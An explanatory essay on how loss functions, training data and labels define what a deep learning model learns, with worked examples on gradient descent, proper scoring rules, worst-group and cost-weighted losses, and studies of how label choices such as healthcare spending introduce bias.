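# How the loss function and training data specify the objective of a deep learning system

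## What a training objective is made of

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples, whereas in ordinary programming a developer writes out the steps the computer follows. The developer sets up a program with many adjustable numbers, often millions or more, collects inputs paired with the outputs they should produce, and runs an automatic procedure that changes the numbers until the program's outputs are close to the collected ones. The International AI Safety Report (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI, describes how developers build chatbots, image generators, coding agents and predictors of protein structure this way.

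Developers have to convey what they want mainly through the training examples and the loss function, which scores the system's outputs against those examples, because the training procedure has no separate place to state the system's purpose. How fully the examples and loss function can specify a goal depends on how each works.

### The parts

A model is a function that takes numbers as input and returns numbers as output. The output depends on the input and on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers (also called weights in a neural network). Ajeya Cotra's *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* begins with a very simple case, the straight line y = a·x + b, where a and b are the parameters. Setting a = 24.578 and b = 3.87 gives one particular function, which might forecast ice cream sales from the temperature, and other values give other functions. *Introduction*, the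 opening chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, compares the parameters to knobs and uses the term “family of models” for the set of all programs that turning the knobs can produce.

A neural network is a template with many more blanks, called weights. Cotra's example takes in three numbers, puts out two, and has ten weights. Six of the weights combine the three inputs into two weighted sums. Each sum then passes through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The other four weights combine the two results into two new sums, which pass through the same function to become the output. A "deep" network has many such layers. The largest networks in 2021, when Cotra was writing, had hundreds of billions of weights, and a big enough network can represent virtually any function from one list of numbers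 to another. The template therefore rules out very few functions by itself, so most of the narrowing has to come from somewhere else.

Much of a training objective comes from the dataset, which in the simplest case consists of inputs and labels. A label is the recorded answer for an input. In ImageNet, a well-known collection of photographs, people supplied labels such as "bicycle" or "beagle". Inputs and labels must both be converted to numbers. A photograph becomes a list of pixel values. A label chosen from a thousand possibilities becomes a list of a thousand numbers, with a 1 in the position for "beagle", for example, and a 0 everywhere else. The model can output a list of the same length, with a probability in each position, so that a formula can compare the output with the label.

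That formula is the loss function. It takes an output and a target and returns one number, where lower is better. The target is whatever training pushes the model towards on a given input, which for labelled photographs is normally the label. A common loss for numerical predictions is squared error, the square of the difference between output and target. For classifying photographs, developers train on a smoother loss than the count of mistakes, which scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A tiny change to one weight usually leaves that count unchanged, so it doesn't show which way to move the weight. Developers report the count separately.

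### One step of training

Suppose a developer wants a program that estimates taxi fares from distance. The dataset holds a single trip of 2 kilometres, with a label of £6. The model has one parameter, w, a price per kilometre, so its output is w·x. The loss is squared error, and w happens to start at 1. One step of training goes like this:

1. Run the model on the input. It gives 1 × 2 = £2.
2. Compute the loss: (2 − 6)² = 16.
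3. Compute the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as w rises. For squared error the slope is 2·(w·x − y)·x, which here comes to 2 × (−4) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the loss.
4. Move w a little way downhill. The rule, as *Supervised Learning Using Gradient Descent* gives it, is: new w = old w − (step size × slope). With a step size of 0.05, w becomes 1 − 0.05 × (−16) = 1.8.

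The model now outputs £3.60, and the loss has dropped from 16 to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps move w towards 3, where the output is £6 and the loss is zero. The steps have to be small. With a step size of 0.3, the first step would have raised w to 5.8 and nearly doubled the loss, from 16 to 31.36.

Gradient descent applies this procedure to every weight at once, over and over. The gradient is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and it gives the useful direction for all of them in one calculation. A cruder method would make random changes to the weights and keep whichever helped, but as Cotra points out, with billions of weights, trying enough changes would take far too much computation. In practice, each step uses a small batch of examples, a variant called stochastic gradient descent.

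Apart from the shape of the model, the developer's wishes affected this calculation only through the number 6 and the decision to square the difference.

### Training loss and population loss

One trip makes a poor dataset. With n examples, the quantity that gradient descent lowers is the average loss over all of them, the training loss (statisticians say "empirical risk"):

training loss of f = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

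Here f is the model with its parameters at some particular setting, xᵢ and yᵢ are the i-th input and label, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The developer, though, has little use for fares that passengers have already paid. What matters is how the program does on trips still to come. Let P be the probability distribution that trips and their recorded fares come from. The population loss, or "true risk", is the loss to expect on a fresh draw from it:

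population loss of f = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

Both definitions are standard, and *Theory of Deep Learning*, a Princeton text, gives them side by side. Developers can compute only the training loss, because P is unknown. *Model Selection, Underfitting, and Overfitting*, another chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, describes the population quantity as the error on an infinite stream of new examples. Developers have a finite sample, and the usual way to estimate a mean is to average over a random sample. For a function fixed in advance, the training loss equals the population loss on average, and the typical error of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

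That reasoning requires the examples to be drawn independently and from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on later. The textbook's chapter *Generalization* calls this the IID assumption (for "independent and identically distributed"). The chapter acknowledges that this is a strong assumption, but also that without some assumption linking the distributions of the training data and the later data, there would be no reason to expect one to help with predictions on the other.

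Training violates the other condition, that the function was fixed in advance. Gradient descent arrives at its parameter values because they do well on these particular examples, so the training loss tends to be lower than the loss on new examples. Developers usually deal with this by using a test set, a batch of examples they keep out of training and use only for measurement. *Generalization in Classification* treats the average error on such a set as an estimate of a mean, and the estimate can be quite precise. If a classifier gets 10% of 10,000 held-out photographs wrong, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points.

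*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) uses "training" to mean lowering the empirical risk on a finite dataset and "learning" to mean lowering the expected risk on the underlying distribution. The two usually go together, but in overfitting the training loss falls while the loss on held-out examples rises. One of the paper's examples is a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A network can fit that example and answer "chair" for that photograph, though it would not have done so if the photograph had been missing from the training set. The paper also describes "grokking", in which a network fits its training data perfectly but does badly on held-out data, and starts to do well there only after many more steps.

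### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers of large models train them in stages, with different data and different scores.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. According to the International AI Safety Report, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For a language model, the target is typically the next piece of the text, so nobody has to write labels. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but is not tailored to any particular task.

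Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller dataset that developers pick for a purpose. The report's example is a large collection of radiological images. For a chatbot, the dataset might be questions paired with good answers. The training works the same way as in the taxi example and starts from the pretrained weights.

Reinforcement learning uses rewards instead of recorded answers. The model produces outputs, each output receives a reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. In a game, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and playing the games creates the data. For language models, the reward is often based on human judgements, usually through a reward model, a second network that developers train on people's comparisons of outputs to predict which ones people will prefer. In mathematics and coding, the reward often comes from a checker,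 a program that scores outputs automatically, such as a test suite. *Optimization and Deep Learning* notes that maximizing an objective is equivalent to minimizing its negative, so a reward can be treated as a loss with the sign flipped. "Objective function" is the usual term for either.

### The account, its three claims and its three gaps

*The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2024) uses image recognition to explain what the loss and objective functions are for. The loss function measures "how close the model is to the correct prediction" on a single data point. The objective function is a way of configuring the system "to bring it closer to some ground truth provided during model training", where ground truth means the labels that developers treat as correct, however those labels were produced. The objective function is also "a proxy for what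 we want the system to do". LaCroix adds that a low loss is a success only relative to the chosen metric and to how good the proxy is. If the proxy is good, optimising it amounts to optimising the real objective.

Little of this is specific to LaCroix. In the lecture slides *Deep Learning*, Schmidt-Thieme tells students to compare a model's predictions with the observed ground truth, and explains that closer is better and that the loss function defines "close". Nyrup (2026), reviewing LaCroix's 2025 book in *Travis LaCroix’s Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, is "fully on board" with its treatment of objectives as proxies but doubts several parts of its wider theory, which borrows from the economics of delegation. Nyrup also notes that the book's official definition mentions only the objective function, although a later chapter discusses other proxies along the way.

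*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) emphasizes those other proxies. It treats the task developers choose as a proxy for a real-world problem, the objective function as a proxy for the true objective, and the training and test data as proxies for real-world distributions. In its example of predictive policing, the stated goal is to reduce crime, the task is to predict where crime will happen, and the data are past arrests, which LaCroix considers a better measure of police activity than of crime. LaCroix adds that, for the model, the proxy is the objective. In the training step above, the slope depends on the recorded label but not on what the label was meant to measure.

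The account contains three claims, and one can hold while another fails:

1. The loss measures closeness to a target.
2. The data define the target.
3. Labels tie the model to human goals.

LaCroix asserts the claim about closeness outright. The claims about data and labels are packed into the phrases "ground truth" and "proxy".

There are also three points at which a trained model's behaviour can diverge from what people want. Alignment researchers often distinguish two. According to LaCroix, these are usually called outer alignment, which concerns a misspecified objective, and inner alignment, which concerns behaviour that departs from a well-specified one. The third is the sampling of data, treated separately here, and all three problems can occur in the taxi program.

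One gap is between the intended goal and the recorded target. For example, the developer may want a model to predict the metered fare, but the ledger lists what passengers paid, including tips. A model that matches the ledger perfectly will overestimate the metered fare by the amount of the tip. A longer ledger would not fix this error, and a test set would not reveal it, because its fares also include tips.

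The next gap lies between the recorded target and the training sample. The ledger covers a finite number of trips, perhaps all on weekday afternoons, but the program will also have to price trips on Saturday nights. The average loss over the ledger may be a bad estimate of the loss on the trips the program will have to price, either by chance or because the two sets of trips follow different distributions. LaCroix allows for part of this, noting in a footnote that the empirical risk only approximates the true risk.

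The last gap is between the training sample and the learned function. If the taxi model has a second parameter, so that its output is a·x + b, more than one function fits the single trip of 2 kilometres for £6. Setting a = 3 and b = 0 brings the loss to zero, and so does setting a = 1 and b = 4, which is a flat charge of £4 plus £1 per kilometre. For a trip of 10 kilometres, the first function gives £30 and the second gives £14.

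## What different loss functions ask for from the same data

The taxi ledger listed one fare for its one trip, so the output had a single target. But datasets often contain conflicting labels for the same input. Suppose five people rate a chatbot answer 1, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, and a model has to output a single rating for it. The best number depends on the loss function.

The table gives the average loss of three possible outputs. Absolute loss is the size of the difference between output and label. Zero-one loss is 0 for an exact match and 1 for anything else. Bold marks the lowest figure in each column.

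| Output | Squared loss | Absolute loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 (the mean) | **11.44** | 2.64 | 1.0 |
| 2 (the median) | 13.4 | **2.2** | 0.8 |
| 1 (the most common value, or mode) | 17.2 | 2.4 | **0.6** |

No other output does better than the bold entries. For squared loss, the proof takes two lines. Write c for the output and L(c) for the average loss:

L(c) = (1/5) · [(c − 1)² + (c − 1)² + (c − 2)² + (c − 3)² + (c − 10)²]

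slope of L = (2/5) · (5c − 17) = 2 · (c − 3.4)

The slope is negative below 3.4 and positive above it, so the loss is lowest at 3.4, the mean of the ratings. The same algebra gives the mean for any set of labels. Expanding the squares gives L(c) = 11.44 + (c − 3.4)². The 11.44 is the variance of the ratings, which no output can reduce, and the rest is the squared distance from the mean. Gradient descent therefore moves the output towards 3.4, even though nobody gave that rating.

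With absolute loss, raising the output slightly moves it further from every rating below it and closer to every rating above it by the same amount. The loss is therefore lowest at the median, where as many ratings lie above the output as below it, however far away they are. If a typing error turned the 10 into 100, the mean would rise to 21.4, while the median would stay at 2 and the mode at 1.

Less familiar losses can have surprising minimisers. Many businesses score forecasts by absolute percentage error, which divides the size of each error by the true value. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) shows that this loss tends to reward severe underforecasts. On the five ratings, its minimiser is 1. Gneiting advises anyone who requests a forecast to announce the scoring function in advance or name the feature they want, such as the mean.

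Some features of a distribution have no suitable loss. Zero-one loss cannot find the mode of continuous measurements, because the chance of an exact match is zero and every output has an expected loss of 1. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler (2021), in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*, proved that no other loss can find it either, even if every distribution considered is continuous and has a single peak.

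### Losses for probabilities

A classifier usually outputs a probability for each possible answer, and developers can choose a loss whose minimiser is the true probabilities. Suppose ten annotators judge whether a comment is abusive, and seven say yes. (What such a split means for ground truth is a matter for "How labels come to stand for what people want".) If p is the model's probability of "yes", the average log loss over the ten labels is:

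L(p) = −0.7 · ln p − 0.3 · ln(1 − p)

The slope of the loss is −0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p), which is zero when p = 0.7. The loss there is about 0.61 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. It is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.76 at p = 0.9, and 1.39 at p = 0.99.

A loss is proper if reporting the true probabilities minimizes the expected loss, whatever those probabilities are. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to weather forecasting, where Glenn Brier in 1950 looked for a score that forecasters couldn't improve by reporting dishonestly.

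Log loss is strictly proper for any number of possible answers. Let qᵢ be the true probability of answer i, and pᵢ the reported one. The expected loss of reporting p exceeds that of reporting q by the sum of −qᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all answers. Because ln t is never more than t − 1, this excess is at least the sum of (qᵢ − pᵢ), which is zero since both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The excess is zero only when p and q match.

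The expected loss is therefore the sum of the entropy of the labels, which is 0.61 in the example whatever the model does, and the divergence, which is the extra loss from reporting p instead of q. Only the divergence measures how close the model is to its target, which here is a distribution over labels. A mediocre model of a more predictable dataset could easily have a lower loss than a perfect model of these annotators, which still has a loss of 0.61. The same split applies when the labels are pieces of text, as "Text as the target" explains.

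Some plausible losses on probabilities are not proper. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between p and the label, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For a comment that seven in ten annotators labeled yes, the average loss is 0.7 · (1 − p) + 0.3 · p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 1. A model trained this way would assign a probability of 1 to yes, even though three in ten annotators labeled the comment no.

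Two proper losses can also rank the same two imperfect models differently, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that unlimited data would not remove the difference. The Brier score, the squared difference between p and the label, is strictly proper, like log loss. When the true probability is 0.7, a prediction of 0.88 has a better expected Brier score than a prediction of 0.5 (0.242 against 0.25), but a worse expected log loss (0.73 against 0.69). The choice between proper losses matters because models generally don't reach the minimum, and it affects which errors remain.

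### Standing in for accuracy

Developers often want a classifier with a low error rate, which is the average zero-one loss. Gradient descent can't minimise this loss directly because its slope is zero almost everywhere, and methods that don't use gradients help little. According to *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), minimising the error rate exactly is NP-complete for many common families of models, so no known method is fast in every case.

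Developers train on a surrogate, a smoother loss that stands in for the error rate, and then pick the answer with the highest score. A surrogate is consistent if pushing its population loss to the minimum also pushes the error rate to its minimum. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) gives a simple test for two classes and a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. The test uses z, the model's score multiplied by +1 or −1 according to the true class, which is positive when the model is right. The loss is consistent exactly when its slope at z = 0 exists and is negative. Log loss, which is ln(1 + e^(−z)) in this notation, is consistent because its slope at zero is −1/2.

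*Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) explains that consistency concerns the minimum over all possible functions. A real network can represent only a limited family of functions, and its training stops short of the minimum. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* gives bounds for limited families. For log loss, the bound on excess error is proportional to the square root of the excess log loss, so making the bound 10 times smaller requires making the excess log loss 100 times smaller. Mean absolute error has a better bound but is harder to optimise.

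A model that has not reached the minimum of the surrogate loss can have a lower loss than another model and still be less accurate. Suppose one classifier gives a probability of 0.51 to the right answer on each of ten two-class examples. It makes no mistakes and has a log loss of 0.67. Another gives 0.99 to the right answer on nine examples and 0.4 on the tenth, so it makes one mistake but has a log loss of 0.10.

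### Averages and minorities

Training averages each of these losses over the examples, so each kind of example counts in proportion to how common it is. Suppose one rule is always right on 95% of cases and always wrong on a 5% minority, while another is wrong 6% of the time in both groups. A developer who selects by average error will pick the first rule, because its error rate is 5%, even though it fails the minority completely.

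An alternative is to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

worst-group loss of f = the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss of f on group g

By that measure, the first rule scores 100% and the second 6%. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues applied this objective, known as group DRO, to large neural networks in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Their training procedure keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss, and takes gradient steps on the reweighted examples. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

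Ordinary training on Waterbirds reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on the worst group. Switching to the worst-group loss raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9% on Waterbirds and left it at 41.1% on a dataset of celebrity faces. The networks were big enough to fit nearly every training example, which brings both the average and worst-group training losses close to zero, so the failures showed up on new examples instead.

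Group DRO worked much better once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, by penalising large weights or ending training early. With settings tuned for each method, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from the 63.7% of ordinary training to 91.4%, but lowered average accuracy from 97.0% to 93.5%. Giving each group a fixed weight in inverse proportion to its size reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0%. On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, fixed weights did slightly worse than ordinary training (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

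Later work has changed the explanation of that success. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) took networks trained ordinarily and with group DRO, and replaced the last layer of each with one fitted on held-out data with equal numbers from every group. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 68.8% to 91.1%, while the group DRO network's went from 90.6% to 90%. The ordinary network had already learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too much on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022). On these benchmarks, the worst-group loss mostly changed how the network used what it had learned.

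Recent models can still be much less accurate on some groups than on average. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, tested TabPFN-3, a pretrained model for tabular data. When two majority groups made up 90% of the training data, average accuracy across groups was about 66%, and accuracy on the worst group was about 31%. They then trained 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the model, with a worst-group loss on groups estimated by clustering. This raised worst-group accuracy substantially on average across five benchmarks. On income data in which one group made up about 1% of the people, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 8% for ordinary training and 56% for group DRO.

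The results for language models are mixed. In the fine-tuning experiments of *STaR-DRO* (2026), standard group DRO helped a model with 70 billion parameters but made three smaller ones worse, by an average of nearly two points on the main measure. Developers also have to choose the groups, and *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) found that dividing the data into too many small groups spoils training. Methods described as needing no group labels often still use them to choose the final version of the model, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges.

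Noisy labels cause a further difficulty because of the entropy term in log loss. If the labels in one group split seven to three at random, the loss for that group can't go below 0.61. Once every other group is under 0.61, improving those groups doesn't lower the worst-group loss.

### Weighting mistakes by their cost

Averaging also counts a missed case of pneumonia the same as a false alarm. Suppose a hospital considers the missed case 99 times as bad, and a model estimates the probability of pneumonia as p. If a false alarm has a loss of 1, leaving the X-ray unflagged has an expected loss of 99p, and flagging it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Flagging is better when 99p > 1 − p, which means p is above 1%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the two losses. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes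 Decision Support* (2026) gives this formula and warns that it depends on accurate probabilities.

The hospital's engineers could use the costs in either of two places. They could put them in the loss, multiplying the log loss on every pneumonia case by 99. Or they could train on plain log loss and adjust the probabilities afterwards:

adjusted p = 99p / (99p + (1 − p))

The adjustment turns a probability of 1% into 50%, so picking the more likely answer afterward is the same as applying the 1% threshold. It turns 5% into 84%, and 50% into 99%. A network trained with the weighted loss would also output these adjusted probabilities if it learned everything that can be learned from the X-rays.

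Engineers often choose the weighted loss because they expect a network to learn more of what matters if training reflects how serious each error is. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, call this the "aligned learning premise" and tested it on chest X-rays and images of everyday objects. They trained a 121-layer network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each with a single label (one of several diseases, or "no finding"). In separate experiments, they gave a weight of 99 to one of four conditions, and in another they weighted every class in inverse proportion to its frequency. For everyday objects, they fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, giving extra weight to the hardest class in each (cats and maple trees, respectively). They scaled the weights so that the expected loss before any learning was the same with and without them, and ran every experiment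 five times.

Autor and colleagues then compared both methods by their weighted loss on new images, the quantity that weighted training minimises on its training set. They also measured classification utility, which credits each correct answer in proportion to the weight of its class. The table shows averages over the five runs.

| Class with extra weight | Weighted loss: weights in training | Weighted loss: adjusted afterwards | Utility: weights in training | Utility: adjusted afterwards |
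|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All X-ray classes, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

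Training without the weights and adjusting the outputs afterwards gave a lower weighted loss in every row. In all but the infiltration experiment, the worst of its five runs beat the best run of weighted training. The gains in utility are smaller, and in two rows they are zero to three decimal places, as expected, since a better probability often leads to the same decision. The adjustment was essential, because without it, unweighted training did worse on the weighted loss than weighted training for pneumonia.

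Autor and colleagues explain the result by dividing the network's task into learning and choosing. Learning is extracting information from an X-ray so that the probabilities separate the sick from the healthy, and choosing is turning a given probability into an output. The division shows how weights affect the slopes that gradient descent follows, though they don't claim that a network really works in two steps. Weights of 99 to 1 give the right output for each probability, but they also push most outputs close to 1, where a better-informed probability hardly changes the loss.

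A two-class example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose a network can't tell a set of images apart and gives each a 50% probability of belonging to the important class. It then learns to sort them into equal halves, one at 20% and the other at 80%. With plain log loss, this lowers the expected loss from 0.693 to 0.500. With 99-to-1 weights, scaled to average 1, the best output goes from 99% for every image to 96% for one half and 99.7% for the other. The expected loss then falls only from 0.056 to 0.048, less than a twentieth of the drop with plain log loss. According to Autor and colleagues, making all the weights bigger would not help in practice, because engineers would have to reduce the step size to match.

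The experiments support the practical advice more firmly than they support this explanation. Autor and colleagues note that weighting reduces the value of learning over most of the range of probabilities but raises it at the extremes. Only 0.3% of the training images are labeled pneumonia, so many of the relevant probabilities are very low, where the two-class argument is weakest. A rival explanation from statistics is that uneven weights make an estimate noisier. Autor and colleagues reply that, if this were the reason, the unweighted network should have outperformed the weighted one even without the adjustment. But the unadjusted outputs were trained for a different target, so noise could still partly explain why the adjusted ones did better.

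LaCroix's account implies that optimising a good enough proxy amounts to optimising the real objective. In these experiments, the weighted loss was the real objective, at least for the weighted-loss columns, and training on it directly gave a worse weighted loss.

### Where the result may not carry over

Autor and colleagues studied classification with many classes. Three of them had earlier studied pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found small effects in the same direction. If a model could learn everything about its inputs, the order of the steps would make no difference.

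Building the goal into training can also work better than adjusting the threshold afterwards. *Imbalanced Classification under Capacity Constraints* (2026) considers classifiers that have to respect a capacity limit, as when a clinic can follow up only so many patients. Its classifier scores each case using a chosen number of the most similar past cases. At every level of class imbalance compared, choosing that number with the limit in mind gave better results than choosing it first and then moving the threshold, which can't correct scores computed with the wrong number.

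Adjusting afterwards also requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 1% of the cases given a 1% probability are positive. Some common remedies for rare classes damage calibration. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that changing the mix of classes in the training data did so in ensembles of decision trees, though a correction step after training removed about two-thirds of the calibration error. A hospital that applied the 1% threshold to uncorrected probabilities could flag far too many patients or far too few.

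Finally, the formula works only with a fixed list of classes and a probability for each, and Autor and colleagues leave out interactive and sequential tasks. A chatbot's reply or an agent's series of actions doesn't come from a short, fixed list, so developers who consider some mistakes in those settings much worse than others have no equally simple correction to apply after training.

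## How labels come to stand for what people want

One argument that labels tie a model to human goals is that the training loss is calculated from the model's outputs and the recorded examples, so a fact that nobody recorded can't change it. Suppose two taxi companies train the same network on the same ledger, with the same loss, the same random starting weights and the same order of examples. One company wants to predict the metered fare, and the other wants to predict what passengers will pay, including the tip. Both companies get exactly the same model. To get different models, they have to change something that enters the calculation. In supervised training (training on labelled examples), that usually means the examples, the labels or the loss.

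Jaton (2021) reaches a similar view from sociology in *Assessing biases, relaxing moralism*. Jaton argues that ground-truth datasets "define what needs to be learned" and also provide the standard for measuring success. Jaton calls making them "ground-truthing" and divides it into defining the problem, collecting the data and labelling the targets. *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, a later essay for Issues in Science and Technology, draws on Jaton's 30 months working with AI teams and stresses that people build these datasets deliberately.

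The argument shows where information about the goal has to enter, but not that the information is correct. For example, the shared ledger suits at most one of the two companies. Developers can also add information about the goal when they choose the network, decide when to stop training, and pick one trained version over another, but they usually make these choices by checking outputs against more labels. Jaton found the same habit in papers on unsupervised methods, which train without labels. The papers still use labelled datasets to show that the methods work.

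Training treats labels as correct because nothing in the procedure can override them. Whether they are reliable depends on how people made them.

### Choosing what to predict

Someone first has to choose a variable to use as the label, and the one people care about is often missing from the records. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that US health systems used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs. The label was each patient's total medical spending in the next year, which the program predicted from a year of insurance claims, leaving out race.

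Obermeyer and colleagues had the program's scores and the medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. A given score corresponded to about the same spending in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the 97th percentile, where the program selected patients automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

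The two findings are consistent because health systems spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. An accurate forecast of spending therefore had to underestimate Black patients' needs. A simulation replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off, which raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

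Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their labels. One predicted total spending, another predicted avoidable spending (on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Among patients held out from training, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black with the total-spending label and 26.7% Black with the chronic-conditions label. Yet each model was reasonably good at predicting the other models' labels. The patients that the total-spending model ranked highest accounted for 16.5% of all costs, and those that the chronic-conditions model ranked highest accounted for 12.1%. A developer who looked only at predictive accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

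Spending was a defensible choice. Sicker patients cost more on average, one purpose of the extra help was to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used programs by how well they predicted cost. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because a patient who never sees a doctor has no diagnoses. The blood tests help because they don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis.

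Human review corrected little of the bias. Doctors reviewed patients with high scores before deciding whom to enroll, and 19.2% of those enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, while enrolling those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%.

### Choosing the cases

A dataset can record the right variable for the wrong cases. *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a study by Shimron and colleagues of public MRI datasets that undocumented processing had made artificially easy. A model's performance dropped by 47% on newly collected scans. As with the tips in the taxi ledger, a test set from the same data would not have revealed the problem.

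ImageNet has a similar limitation, because its photographs are ones that people chose to post on Flickr and other websites in the 2000s. Högberg and colleagues cite an experiment by Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for ImageNet and found that sampling images differently could greatly change measured accuracy, even when the source and labelling process stayed the same.

The choice of cases sometimes affects the labels. A catalogue of fresh craters on Mars counted a crater as fresh only if there were images of the site from before and after the impact. It would leave out a crater formed last year if no spacecraft had photographed the site beforehand.

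### Writing the question

The team also has to word the question that annotators answer. If a school bans meals with high sugar content, the team could ask which meals are high in sugar or which meals break the rule. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether this choice matters with four invented codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, rules about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code listed three features, any one of which was a violation.

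For each code, the researchers used 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Some annotators answered yes or no for each feature without seeing the rule, and the researchers recorded a violation if an annotator answered yes for any feature. Others read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Twenty people labelled each item under each method.

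Labels from annotators who saw only the features showed more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two methods gave significantly different labels for 3.5% of the comments, 37.8% of the meals, and 63.3% of the meals that annotators found most contentious.

Part of the gap could come from small mistakes adding up. If a person wrongly says yes to each of three features 5% of the time, independently, an item with none of them has a 14% chance of being labeled a violation (1 − 0.95³). But annotators who saw the rule were also less likely to mark 11 of the 12 individual features, which accumulated mistakes wouldn't explain. The gap also remained when Balagopalan and colleagues gave people context for each code, such as telling them that the clothes were for an office or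 school, so a lack of context doesn't explain it either.

The researchers suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone. Annotators judging a violation may treat a false accusation as the worse mistake and require more evidence, the reverse of what the hospital does in the pneumonia example. If so, the wording of the question changes how serious annotators consider each kind of mistake, and their labels reflect that judgment.

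Balagopalan and colleagues then trained networks on each set of labels and tested them against held-out judgements from people who had seen the rule. Networks trained on the feature answers were less accurate and wrongly classified more items as violations. Their accuracy fell by about as much as it would have if 20% to 40% of the training labels had been corrupted, or 50% to 95% of the examples thrown away. On the forum comments, better labels improved a small language model's accuracy by 5.54%, while switching to a larger model with the old labels improved it by 2.12%, though results on the comments varied a lot between runs.

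These numbers don't prove that the more lenient judgements are right. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to judge first and give reasons afterwards, and their annotators were all online workers applying made-up rules. But a forum that wants software to reproduce its moderators' decisions should ask its annotators whether posts break its rules, because using answers about features as a cheap substitute gives the software a different target.

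### Choosing the annotators

The answers also depend on who gives them, even among specialists. Researchers often measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

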